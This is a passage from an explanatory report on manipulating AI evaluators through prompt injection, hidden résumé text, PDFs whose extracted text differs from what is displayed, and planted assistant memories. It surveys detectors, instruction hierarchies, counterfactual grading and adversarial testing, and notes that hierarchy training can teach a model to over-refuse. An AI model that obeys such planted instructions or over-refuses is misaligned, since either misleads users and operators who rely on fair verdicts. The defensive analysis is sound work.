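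The researchers then repeated the tests with PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected text before the evaluator reads the passage. A false positive is a relevance rating higher than the one a human gave.

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B: false positives | Qwen3-32B: false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Instructions | 18–69% | 31–62% |
| The query itself | 25–31% | 30–38% |
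| Instructions, after PromptArmor | 19–25% | 28–30% |
| The query itself, after PromptArmor | 19–21% | 28–30% |
| Reworded query, after PromptArmor | 19–23% | 27–32% |
| Irrelevant text, after PromptArmor | 18–24% | 28–35% |

The ranges cover the eight languages. Instructions worked best in English against GPT-OSS and in Russian against Qwen. A keyword filter that matches only English phrases would miss the Russian instructions, but PromptArmor removed most instructions in any language.

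The researchers conclude that inserted content gets past existing defences when it doesn't look like an instruction. They report that PromptArmor usually didn't flag a repeated query as an injection, and that a modified version caught nearly all repeated queries but missed some reworded ones. The error rates support the conclusion less firmly than these detection results do. With Qwen, irrelevant English text still produced 35% false positives after filtering, well above the baseline. With GPT-OSS, the filtered rates are all close to the baseline, which the paper gives as 22% in one place and 19% in another. The filter also sometimes removed legitimate text, which may have caused some of the remaining errors. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it gives no filtered rate for untouched passages.

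Manipulation can be hard to identify. A page that repeats a customer's question may have been written to fool the evaluator, or it may be a helpful page with a question as its heading.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft (2026) described companies that try to influence an assistant before the customer has asked for a recommendation. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

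In the notation v = E(c, x), most manipulation alters x, the submission. A planted memory alters c, the context in which the evaluator reads every submission, including those of competitors. The assistant may also treat the memory as the user's own preference, since it arrived in the user's message. Someone who inspected the web pages in a later search would find nothing wrong with them.

Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such requests in links from 60 days of email traffic. The requests came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Companies could use free software to make the buttons, which required no technical skill.

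Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The finding is good evidence that ordinary companies are willing to try to influence AI assistants, but not that doing so brings them customers.

### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text that software could extract but a person could hardly see, then used a language model to judge whether the text was hidden deliberately. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

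More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden professional content, usually lists of skills. Based on the study's percentages, about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. News reports have wrongly put that figure at 1%. The researchers call both kinds prompt injection, but a hidden list of skills works as false or concealed evidence and doesn't instruct the evaluator to do anything.

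The practice is older than AI screening. In the longer of the study's two collections, the flagged share was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when many applicants were probably trying to match an employer's keyword search. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity spread the idea and fear of being caught later discouraged it, but they have no direct evidence for either.

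They call 1% a conservative lower bound, which is doubtful because they estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both of their detection methods had cleared, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a miss rate of 2% or 3%. The true figure could be somewhat lower than 1% or well above it.

The study didn't test whether these applicants ranked higher, because the records contained no hiring decisions and the researchers didn't want to interfere with real applications. The researchers suggest that fabricated qualifications may work more reliably than instructions, since many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites this as a finding of the study, but it is only a hypothesis.

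The best evidence on rank comes from synthetic résumés. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked ten applicants for an IT support job. In one test, all ten had five years' experience, and one résumé contained either a sentence of praise or an instruction to rank the applicant above the rest.

| Added text | Average places gained, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Average places gained, GPT-4o-mini |
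|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Order | 4.1 | 2.4 |

When half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, a command moved a less experienced applicant up by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Praise moved such an applicant up 3 places with DeepSeek and none with GPT-4o-mini. So a clear difference in qualifications did not reliably protect the better candidates. But these sentences resemble the rare kind of hidden text in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and neither study measured how a hidden list of skills affects an applicant's rank.

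An applicant might also gain without hiding anything, if the screener prefers text written by its own model. Baxi and colleagues cite earlier work on this self-preference in hiring, but they couldn't measure it because the résumés they used shared one template. For the repackaged papers, self-preference could explain at most half a point out of 10. In a close ranking, that would be enough to move an applicant from fourth to first, and the applicant may not know which model the employer uses.

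### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

Sellers can reasonably write with AI systems in mind. Search companies have long encouraged them to use their customers' words, and clear descriptions help people as well as agents. Sellers who refuse to adapt also lose places in the rankings to those who do. Some sellers go further and treat an assistant's memory as another marketing channel. The makers of the tools behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons advertise them as a way to grow, in the same terms as ordinary SEO.

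Microsoft instead compares the buttons to adware, software that forces advertisements on people without their informed consent. Platforms have good reason to object to sellers' influence, because they need users to trust their recommendations. But they are also protecting their own influence, since they sell prominent positions to advertisers and position can sway AI agents. In the mock shop, moving a product up one row offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

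Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, notes that hiding white text on a white page was already an SEO trick 25 years ago. It also describes a 2026 Connecticut court case in which a man representing himself hid instructions to AI models in his filings. The judge penalised him even though the attempt failed, reasoning that the other side should be able to see anything meant to influence a decision. This standard also suits rankings, because competitors can't respond to hidden claims.

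Martinez proposes judging an edit by whether it is truthful, preserves the meaning, is disclosed, and contains no hidden instructions. By this test, a concealed list of skills is manipulation even if the applicant has every skill on it. Truthfulness is the hardest part to enforce. An agent that reads only the seller's page can't verify a claim that 10,000 customers bought the product, so a false claim gives a seller the same advantage as a true one.

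Some edits pass the whole test and still distort the ranking. "9 out of 10 keep it" is true, visible and contains no instruction, yet it swayed GPT-4o in the product's favor more than any other sentence in the table. It would be odd to punish a seller for writing it, because the fault lies with the evaluator, and the operator is the one who can fix that.

### When every competitor adapts

If all five sellers in the opening example gain half a point, the order doesn't change and each has paid for a rewrite that gained them nothing. But any seller who doesn't buy a rewrite falls behind. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by buying one, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody did.

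In experiments, the gains shrank as more competitors used the same tactics. In Baxi and colleagues' tests with equally qualified applicants, the advantage of adding text fell towards zero with DeepSeek once about 80% of the résumés contained it. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports that unoptimised web pages lost visibility when their competitors optimised theirs. When 80% of competitors had done so, pages optimised with a single strategy were less visible than unoptimised pages had been when nobody had optimised. Some of this is arithmetic, since five pages that share one answer have an average share of 20% whatever they contain.

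The ranking itself can get worse even if no seller keeps an advantage. The merit-plus-error model from the best-of-100 example shows how, with a boost from rewriting in place of the error. The average boost doesn't matter, because it raises everyone equally. Differences between boosts do matter, since some pages happen to suit the evaluator better than others. The correlation between score and merit is

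r = σₘ / √(σₘ² + σ_b²),

where σₘ and σ_b are the standard deviations of merit and of the boost. Without any boost, r is 1, and the better of two items always ranks higher. If the boosts vary as much as merit does, r falls to 0.71, and the better item ranks higher only 75% of the time. The boosts can also change with every model update, so that different sellers benefit each month while customers keep getting worse recommendations.

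An agent may ignore manipulation when several options use it. In one of the 2024 experiments, Claude 3 Opus chose between several news tools, one of which had a description calling it neutral. A single manipulative description could override Claude's preference for the neutral tool, but when several tools had such descriptions, Claude chose the neutral tool or none. GPT-4 mostly ignored the neutral tool, so the developers of the other tools each had an incentive to use manipulative descriptions, even though all of those tools were chosen less often once several did.

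Making manipulation less reliable may not stop sellers from using it. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models their competition as an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which sellers might refrain from attacking to avoid later retaliation. In this model, capping the success rate of attacks doesn't meaningfully reduce the incentive to attack. One plausible reason is that a lower success rate also makes retaliation less damaging, and so less of a deterrent. The result depends on sellers being able to recognise an attack and respond to it, which would be hard for product C's seller, whose page vanished from view while its score stayed the same.

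## Defences built into the evaluator

An operator can't stop sellers, authors and applicants from tailoring their submissions to its evaluator, but it controls how the evaluator reads them. The operator can add a defence at each step of an assessment, from converting the file to acting on the verdict.

### Reading what a person would see

If the operator's software turns each page into an image and reads the words from it with optical character recognition (OCR), text that no reader can see never reaches the evaluator. Some models can also read the image directly.

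Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways in which a PDF can display one thing and give extraction software another, and tried them on seven commercial language-model services. Each service let through at least 12 of the 25 when accessed through its official developer interface. Some of the 25 use no hidden text, so a filter that deletes invisible text can't stop them. The page displays every word, but the software extracts different words, or the same words in a different order. The models usually accepted the planted text as part of the document. Training them to resist instructions wouldn't have helped, because the text made ordinary claims instead of giving orders.

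Whether misleading text reached the model depended more on the conversion software than on the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received misleading text from the same 15 constructions. GPT-5.4 received it from 21 constructions when accessed through OpenAI's service and from 17 when accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. An operator that moves a model to a different host may therefore gain or lose protection without knowing it.

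Gemini 3's web chat, which seems to have read pages as images, resisted all 25 attacks in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages it apparently switched to extracting text, and 21 of the 25 attacks worked. Liu and Ming suspect that the switch saves money, and the user gets no sign of it. Rendering pages as images protects an evaluator only if the operator renders every page or refuses documents too long to render.

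In one study's tests, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per paper. A scanner built for the study took under 0.3 seconds because it only checks the file for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the displayed text. It found structures that replace visible words in only 0.02% of 4,722 academic papers, but it reported unusual font data with high confidence in 6.81% of them. Most of those papers are presumably innocent, so a report of unusual font data is a reason to render the page but weak grounds for accusing the author.

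An evaluator that reads only the image is safe from a hidden instruction, but the operator never learns that someone planted one. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that inspects only the extracted text may miss an attack inside an image. To catch both kinds of attack, an operator has to keep both the image and the extracted text and report the differences.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that detects hidden instructions in documents. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a model, renders the part of the page where each passage should appear, and raises an alarm if the words are missing from the image. It found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly résumés and preprints. But Murray had collected many of these documents by searching for phrases known from earlier cases, and the tool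 looks for similar phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects instructions with unfamiliar wording.

The tool also raised three alarms among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, all false and caused by OCR errors. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers that year, so either authors had removed them from the published versions or the tool missed them. The tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, so checking AAAI's 22,977 papers on one such laptop would have taken about 18 days.

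Converting every submission to the same plain layout also prevents Markdown formatting from influencing the grade. However, it removes tables and headings, and it leaves wording and length unchanged.

### Marking the submission as data

The software then combines the converted text with the criteria. It can put markers around the submission, repeat the criteria after it, or warn the evaluator to ignore instructions inside it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compared these measures with several others on evaluators that scored machine translations. An attack counted as successful if the score rose even slightly more than the translation's measured quality did. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded (66% in the comparison for the structured format).

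| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Criteria repeated after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning to the evaluator | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| A language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| The same filter, applied passage by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
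| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |

For the detector and the two filters, the last column is the share of innocent submissions they let through. For the other defences, it is a measure of how well the defence preserved the evaluator's scores on innocent submissions.

The first three defences need no extra model calls, but they had no measurable effect. Most of the models in the study were small and open. The frontier models in Subramanian's tests, which were given a light warning, did far better, but those tests had no version without the warning, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed.

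Training can separate an evaluator's instructions from the content it grades more firmly than markers do. Developers train models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text that a tool returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these levels and raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning the hierarchy. An evaluator trained this way might mark down any submission that contains a command, if it learned to refuse too much.

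The hierarchy seems weakest against instructions in tool results, where an agent needs it most. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026), models followed the higher-priority instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between operator and user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool's result, which is how fetched pages reach an agent. Several models also resisted unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of a response. A score is part of the response, so models may also be worse at resisting an instruction to raise it. The hierarchy can't help an operator whose software pastes the criteria and the submission into one message, because both then have the same priority.

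### Detecting injected instructions

A detector examines the submission before the evaluator reads it, and either blocks the whole submission or deletes the suspicious part. The language-model detector in the table more than halved the success rate of attacks and needs only one extra model call per submission. The study rates it as the best balance of the eight. But it also rejected a third of innocent translations on average, though the rate varied widely between languages. At the average rate, the advertising platform in the earlier example would block about 327,000 of its 980,000 compliant advertisements.

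Single words often cause detectors to raise false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two advanced detectors had learned a shortcut: they treated words such as "ignore" as signs of malicious text, so they flagged harmless sentences that contained them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) repeated the test on newer safety classifiers, using innocent prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, raised no false alarms. The shortcut is therefore avoidable, but the test used only innocent prompts, so it doesn't measure how many injections LLaDA-Guard would catch.

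Papers about prompt injection are the hardest for a detector to judge, because they have to quote attacks. A quoted attack can have the same wording as a real one, so a detector that sees only the words can't tell them apart. Murray's paper contains many such quotations, but his tool would pass them because it flags only passages that are both suspicious and invisible. That rule suits a conference, where an author who gives the reviewer visible instructions risks embarrassment, but it works badly for an advertising platform, because a scammer doesn't need to hide instructions on a page that no employee reads.

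Deleting only the suspicious part of a text is less drastic than blocking the whole text, but it can also remove honest content. The PromptArmor filter, which works by deletion, may have made the evaluator slightly harsher in relevance tests by Vo and colleagues. After filtering, GPT-OSS-20B rated 4% to 8% of passages lower than people did. For untouched passages, the paper reports 3% in one part and 5% in another.

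None of the attackers in the comparison of eight defences adapted to the defence they faced. In work from 2025 and 2026, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and the studies that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises, attackers who adapted to published defences got past nearly all of them, usually in more than half of their attempts. Biswas and colleagues published the structure of the prompts for AAAI's AI reviewer but withheld the wording, to make it harder for authors to optimise against the reviewer. Secrecy delays attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria, and an attacker who sees enough scores may not need the wording.

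### Why removing instructions leaves presentation-only edits in place

A defence that perfectly deleted instructions from a submission would turn a page with a planted order back into the original page, and the score would fall back to what the original page would get. Flattering wording contains no instructions, so the same defence would leave it in place and the score would stay inflated. The defence could remove that inflation only by deleting the flattering passage, which in a reworded paper is the abstract.

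For a related reason, the instruction hierarchy fails against an abstract reworded to make the paper's claims sound better. The hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, and the rewording creates no conflict, since the evaluator is following its criteria when it reads the abstract to weigh the claims.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between attacks that give instructions and attacks that work through content. Filters recognise the first kind by features typical of commands, while the second kind requires checking whether several models give consistent verdicts. That check cannot be built into a single evaluator, but the operator can still change the questions the evaluator is asked.

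### Narrow questions and quoted evidence

How a paper describes its experiments can sway a reviewer who is asked a broad question, such as how convincing the experiments are, but it has less influence on the answer to a narrow question. Calling two datasets "complementary data regimes" helped one repackaged paper, but it wouldn't have changed the answer to "On how many datasets did the authors test the method?"

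The comparison of eight defences also supports this indirectly. Attacks on evaluators that compared answers succeeded most often on summaries of code (74.0%) and news text (69.6%), where quality is partly a matter of taste. They succeeded 28% to 31% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual recall. Success also varied by model, with the average on mathematics ranging from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

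The wording of the evaluator's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With a plain prompt, an attack that imitates the end of the grading task succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of comparisons. With the much longer prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it succeeded in 96.3%. The researchers then replaced parts of the Arena-Hard prompt one at a time, keeping the changes that lowered the attack's success against another model. The revised prompt cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B to 14.2%. Both the original and revised Arena-Hard prompts told the evaluator to write its own answer first and explain its choice, so sensible instructions don't guarantee protection, and operators have to test their own prompts against attacks.

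The operator can also require the evaluator to quote a passage for each criterion it credits. An ordinary program can then check that the passage exists and appears in the version a person would see. This catches credit given for content that isn't in the submission, and the regrading in *OPD Before RL* suggests that it can lower scores a lot. But the check can't establish whether a quoted claim is true.

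Order swapping reduces the advantage an answer gets from its position. The evaluator compares two answers twice, with their positions exchanged, and the operator counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons and does little against manipulation contained in the answer itself. The 96.3% figure for Mistral-7B already averages over both orders, so the attack must have won in both orders for at least 92.5% of the pairs, and swapping would have missed those cases.

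Narrow questions take work to write and several model calls to answer. Like the rubrics used in training, they also miss any fault nobody thought to ask about.

### Grading against a false answer

A reference answer gives the evaluator something to compare a submission with, but Zhao and colleagues' evaluators had one and still approved punctuation marks. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, use the reference to test the evaluator as well as the answer. Their target is the "blind attack", a submission that wins approval whatever the true answer is. For a question q and a submission x of this kind, any two reference answers a₁ and a₂ give the same chance of approval:

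P(approve | q, x, a₁) = P(approve | q, x, a₂).

The evaluator grades the submission twice, once against the true reference and once against an unrelated false one. An honest answer should pass only against the true reference. For example, if the question is which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics and the false reference is "penguin", the answer "Salt Lake City" should pass the first grading and fail the second.

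| Against "Salt Lake City" | Against "penguin" | Likely submission | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | "Salt Lake City" | Correct |
| Pass | Pass | Text that wins approval regardless of the answer | Attack |
| Fail | Fail | "Denver" | Wrong |
| Fail | Pass | "Penguin", or a slip by the evaluator | Wrong |

An operator needs to run the second grading only on submissions that pass the first. If a false reference happens to overlap with the true one, the evaluator might flag an honest answer. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references and combining the results, which requires another call for each additional reference.

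The test used 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that only reworded the question. With standard grading, OpenAI's o1 approved 599 of the 600 attacks. With the second grading, it approved one and flagged no correct answers as attacks. GPT-4o went from approving 575 attacks to approving 2, but it flagged 19 correct answers. Weaker models did poorly with the second grading. GPT-3.5 Turbo still approved 127 attacks, and the small Llama 3.1 8B flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers.

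The results for the stronger models look better than they are. The standard prompt told the evaluator to approve input that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does, so the prompt helped to create the weakness. The second prompt explicitly told the evaluator to approve a rephrased question. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can recognise a reworded question when told what to do with one, but not that the method detects other kinds of blind attack. Liu and colleagues call their own attack a baseline.

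Grading an answer against both a true and a false reference would probably miss the self-solving that Zhao and colleagues suspect in some evaluators. Such an evaluator would pass a punctuation mark against the true reference and fail it against the false one, because only the true one matches its own solution. A correct answer produces the same pattern in the table.

Counterfactual evaluation needs a reference answer because it depends on two standards that no honest submission can meet at once, such as the answers "Salt Lake City" and "penguin". An advertisement has no single right text, and an honest one could comply with both the platform's real policy and an invented one, so passing both would not show that it was dishonest. The same is true of papers and résumés. The method therefore suits examinations, benchmarks and the training of models on questions with known answers.

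### Training on manipulated examples

An operator that trains its own evaluator can include manipulated submissions in the training data, each labelled with the correct verdict. The clearest success is the evaluator that Zhao and colleagues retrained partly on empty solutions. Training a model to grade ordinary material does not give the same protection. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacks succeeded about equally often against models trained as judges (75.5%) and general-purpose models (75.6%), and they moved the trained judges' scores about twice as far.

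The examples need reliable verdicts. An empty answer is easy to label because it is always wrong. A submission with a planted instruction is nearly as easy to label, because the operator can add the instruction to a submission that has already been graded and keep the grade. Keeping the grade, instead of lowering it, also avoids teaching the evaluator to penalise a page for text that a competitor put there.

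Presentation-only edits are much harder to label, because someone has to establish that rewording the paper left its merit unchanged. Neither of the peer-review studies settled that question. If the operator labels real improvements as manipulation, the evaluator will learn to penalise clear writing.

An evaluator trained on a fixed set of examples also learns only about the attacks in that set. Guo and colleagues addressed this by generating new adversarial examples throughout training. They were training the model in which instructions to prioritise, not in grading, so it is not yet known whether the same approach would make an evaluator less sensitive to wording. Operators that rent a closed model may have no access to its training and so depend on what the developer has done.

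### Limiting what a misled evaluator can do

The last defence is to limit what the evaluator can do, assuming that some manipulation will succeed. An evaluator that can only return a score may return a wrong one, but it can't suspend a rival's account or send the submission to someone else. Murray found hidden instructions on real web pages, including one that told the model reading the page to contact an outside address, so that the page's author could track it. Another told the model to delete all data, which an evaluator can't do without a tool for deleting files.

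Limits on reading interfere more with the evaluator's work. An agent that can open any address could obey the first instruction, so the operator might restrict it to approved sites. But the agent then couldn't check the supplement company's dosage study on an unfamiliar site, and the ability to make such checks was a reason for using an agent. The operator can also start each assessment with no memory of earlier ones, so that one submission can't influence the verdict on the next.

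Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a misled model may ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

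That program had an easier job than an evaluator's operator does, because it could compare each response with secrets it already had. No program can tell from a 9 alone whether the score was deserved. It can check that the output is a whole number from 1 to 10, refuse to count a missing verdict as approval, and prevent the assessment from having any other effect. But if the platform runs every advertisement that scores 7 or more, an undeserved 9 will still put one scam in front of customers.

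## Testing evaluators with adversarial content

Before relying on these defences, an operator can try to mislead its own evaluator and count how often the attempts succeed. The operator needs to know the correct verdict for each test submission beforehand, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a changed verdict is an error or a correction.

### Matched pairs and innocent edits

To test its evaluator, the advertising platform could collect old advertisements that several experienced reviewers judged separately, and keep the ones they agreed on. Most should break the rules, since those are the ones a manipulator wants approved, and many should be near the threshold, where a small rise in score changes the decision. If the platform has too few known violations, it can make some. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* used a weak model to write poor answers, and the researchers checked by hand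 that each had the intended faults.

The platform then prepares three versions of each advertisement: the original x, a manipulated version x′, and a version x° with an innocent edit. The innocent edit should match the manipulation in everything except the attempt to influence the verdict. If x′ adds a 40-word instruction in Thai at the end of the page, x° adds 40 words of neutral Thai in the same place. A difference in score between x′ and x° then comes from the instruction, whereas a difference between x′ and x could also come from the extra length or the change of language. Cloudflare's results on malicious scripts were hard to interpret because file size varied along with the share of comments.

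*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changed only the spelling and punctuation of responses, and argues that such small edits can make an evaluator look biased. The researchers didn't check that every altered response kept its meaning, but a platform with a few hundred pages could check every page it altered.

The test also needs edits that change merit, because an evaluator that gave every page 5 out of 10 would never respond to manipulation but would be useless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that builds both kinds of test. One of its tests rewrites a response so that it clearly deserves the opposite verdict. Across four evaluators, the average pass rate on this test was 50% for one set of safety questions and 63% for another.

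People should check edits that software makes. In the RAND study, the edits to essays and short responses needed no correction. But when the software added violations to records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of 16 records.

### Covering the variations

The manipulations should include instructions, presentation-only edits and empty answers. Varying the instructions alone across four languages, two lengths, three positions and three file types makes 72 combinations, and testing each on 300 pairs would take 21,600 pairs. A smaller design assigns the combinations at random to 1,200 pairs, which gives 300 pairs for each language, 400 for each position, 400 for each file type and 600 for each length.

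The smaller design can miss a weakness that appears only in certain combinations, such as the one Wanjura and colleagues found in Gemini 3 Pro. The platform can use the first round to find the combinations with the worst results and then test those more heavily.

Testers should submit real files through the same upload form that advertisers use. Pasting clean text straight into the model skips the extraction software, which can matter more than the model. The platform should also record the text that the model received and the action that followed the verdict. If a manipulated page passes, the record might show that the model obeyed an instruction, that it never received the damaging part of the page, or that it returned no verdict and the software treated this as approval, and each fault needs a different repair. If the evaluator is an agent, the test also has to include outside pages that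 it might fetch.

### Repeating each assessment

The platform has to assess every version several times because of random error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

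If repeated scores of one page have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.32, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.45. A half-point inflation in a single page's score would therefore be hard to tell from chance. Over 100 pages, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.045, or somewhat more if the inflation varies from page to page.

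The RAND results can mislead without this comparison. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt evaluators more than paraphrasing does. On student essays, the average pass rates were 35%, 40% and 52.5% for three layout changes and 60% for paraphrases. But the rate for exact duplicates was only 37.5%, so random variation could explain the poor layout results. Each essay test also used only ten items, and an evaluator that passes six out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

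### What to measure

The mean score shift estimates score inflation across n submissions:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Ē(c, xᵢ′) − Ē(c, xᵢ°)],

where Ē is the average of the repeated scores. A mean shift of 0.1 could come from every page gaining a tenth of a point, which would rarely matter, or from one page in fifty gaining 5 points.

The platform therefore also needs to measure how often a page that should fail passes after manipulation. This rate can differ greatly from how often scores rise. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, the most effective attack raised the scores of poor translations 94.6% of the time, after a correction for any change in quality. Under that attack, evaluators failed to choose the good translation over the poor one only 51.1% of the time, including mistakes they would have made anyway. Li, Xiong and colleagues separately counted the papers whose scores rose at all and those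 that rose to at least 8 out of 10, their acceptance level. Both counts need a control because unusually low scores tend to rise on regrading even without manipulation, through regression to the mean.

A third measure is how many false rejections the defence causes. The platform runs compliant advertisements through the evaluator with and without the defence and compares the rejection rates. The sample should include ones that a crude detector might flag, such as a security software advertisement that quotes a prompt injection.

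Finally, the platform should report the worst result in any category. This invented table shows how an average can hide it:

| Manipulation | Pages that should fail | Wrongly approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Instructions in other languages | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Presentation-only edits | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Empty or irrelevant pages | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| PDFs whose extracted text differs from the visible text | 50 | 21 | 42% |
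| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

An advertiser who discovers the weakness will use PDFs every time, and the evaluator will fail on 42% of them. The overall failure rate of 3% depends on the mix of tests, which the platform chose. Adding another 400 English instructions that fail at the same rate as the existing ones would lower it to 2.3% without making the evaluator any safer. Small categories can also look bad by chance, so the platform should retest the worst one with new pages before drawing conclusions.

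### What no failures can establish

Suppose the evaluator resists all 300 manipulated pages in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 tests, p is about 1%. If all 20,000 violators in the earlier advertising example manipulated their pages, 200 would get through at that rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the platform would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

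Repeated gradings of the same page don't count as independent tests. Grading each of 30 pages ten times produces 300 verdicts, but if the evaluator treats a given page the same way every time, they contain only as much information as 30 tests. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 9.5%. Splitting 300 different pages evenly among 30 categories leaves only ten pages in each, and ten successes in a category are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% there.

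The calculation also assumes that future manipulations resemble a random sample of the tested ones. An attacker who looks for something the testers didn't try breaks that assumption, and running more tests of the same kind can't correct for it.

### Limits on resubmission and feedback

Even a 1% failure rate is dangerous if advertisers can keep submitting new variants. If each variant independently has a probability p of passing, the chance that at least one of k variants passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 5% for five variants, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

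Real attempts are rarely independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested whether planted text could make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the tasks must have failed repeatedly. An advertiser could therefore achieve the 63% with truly different variants, but would probably achieve less with minor rewordings of one page.

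A limit of five submissions per advertisement would keep the chance below 5% in this example. But an advertiser with 20 accounts would still get 100 submissions, so the platform has to count submissions by verified identity or by page similarity. Honest advertisers need to correct mistakes, so the platform could send a sixth submission to a human reviewer instead of refusing it.

Detailed feedback lets an advertiser learn more from each attempt. Suppose a page has ten places where the advertiser can choose between two wordings, and it passes only if all ten choices suit the evaluator. There are 1,024 combinations, and an advertiser who learns only "pass" or "fail" might have to try hundreds. If the advertiser sees an exact score instead, and each choice adds to it separately, about 11 submissions would reveal all ten preferences. Rounding the score, or returning only the decision, removes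 most of this information.

An AI reviewer's written comments may reveal even more to an attacker than its scores. The repackaging attack by Yang, Sha and colleagues used comments and needed at most eight rounds, while the abstract-only attack they compared it with used only scores and needed more than 2,000 model calls per paper. The comparison is loose because the attacks also differed in other ways. Withholding comments would deprive honest authors of feedback they need, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for many decisions. Even with limits on feedback, an attacker could practise on a similar model elsewhere.

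### Fixed test sets and testers who adapt

A fixed set of manipulated submissions takes few resources to run and lets an operator compare two evaluators fairly. However, it doesn't adapt the way real attackers do when their methods fail.

CAISI compared existing and new attacks on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on a held-back set, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old and the test measured hijacked actions, not inflated scores, but an operator who had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk of hijacking.

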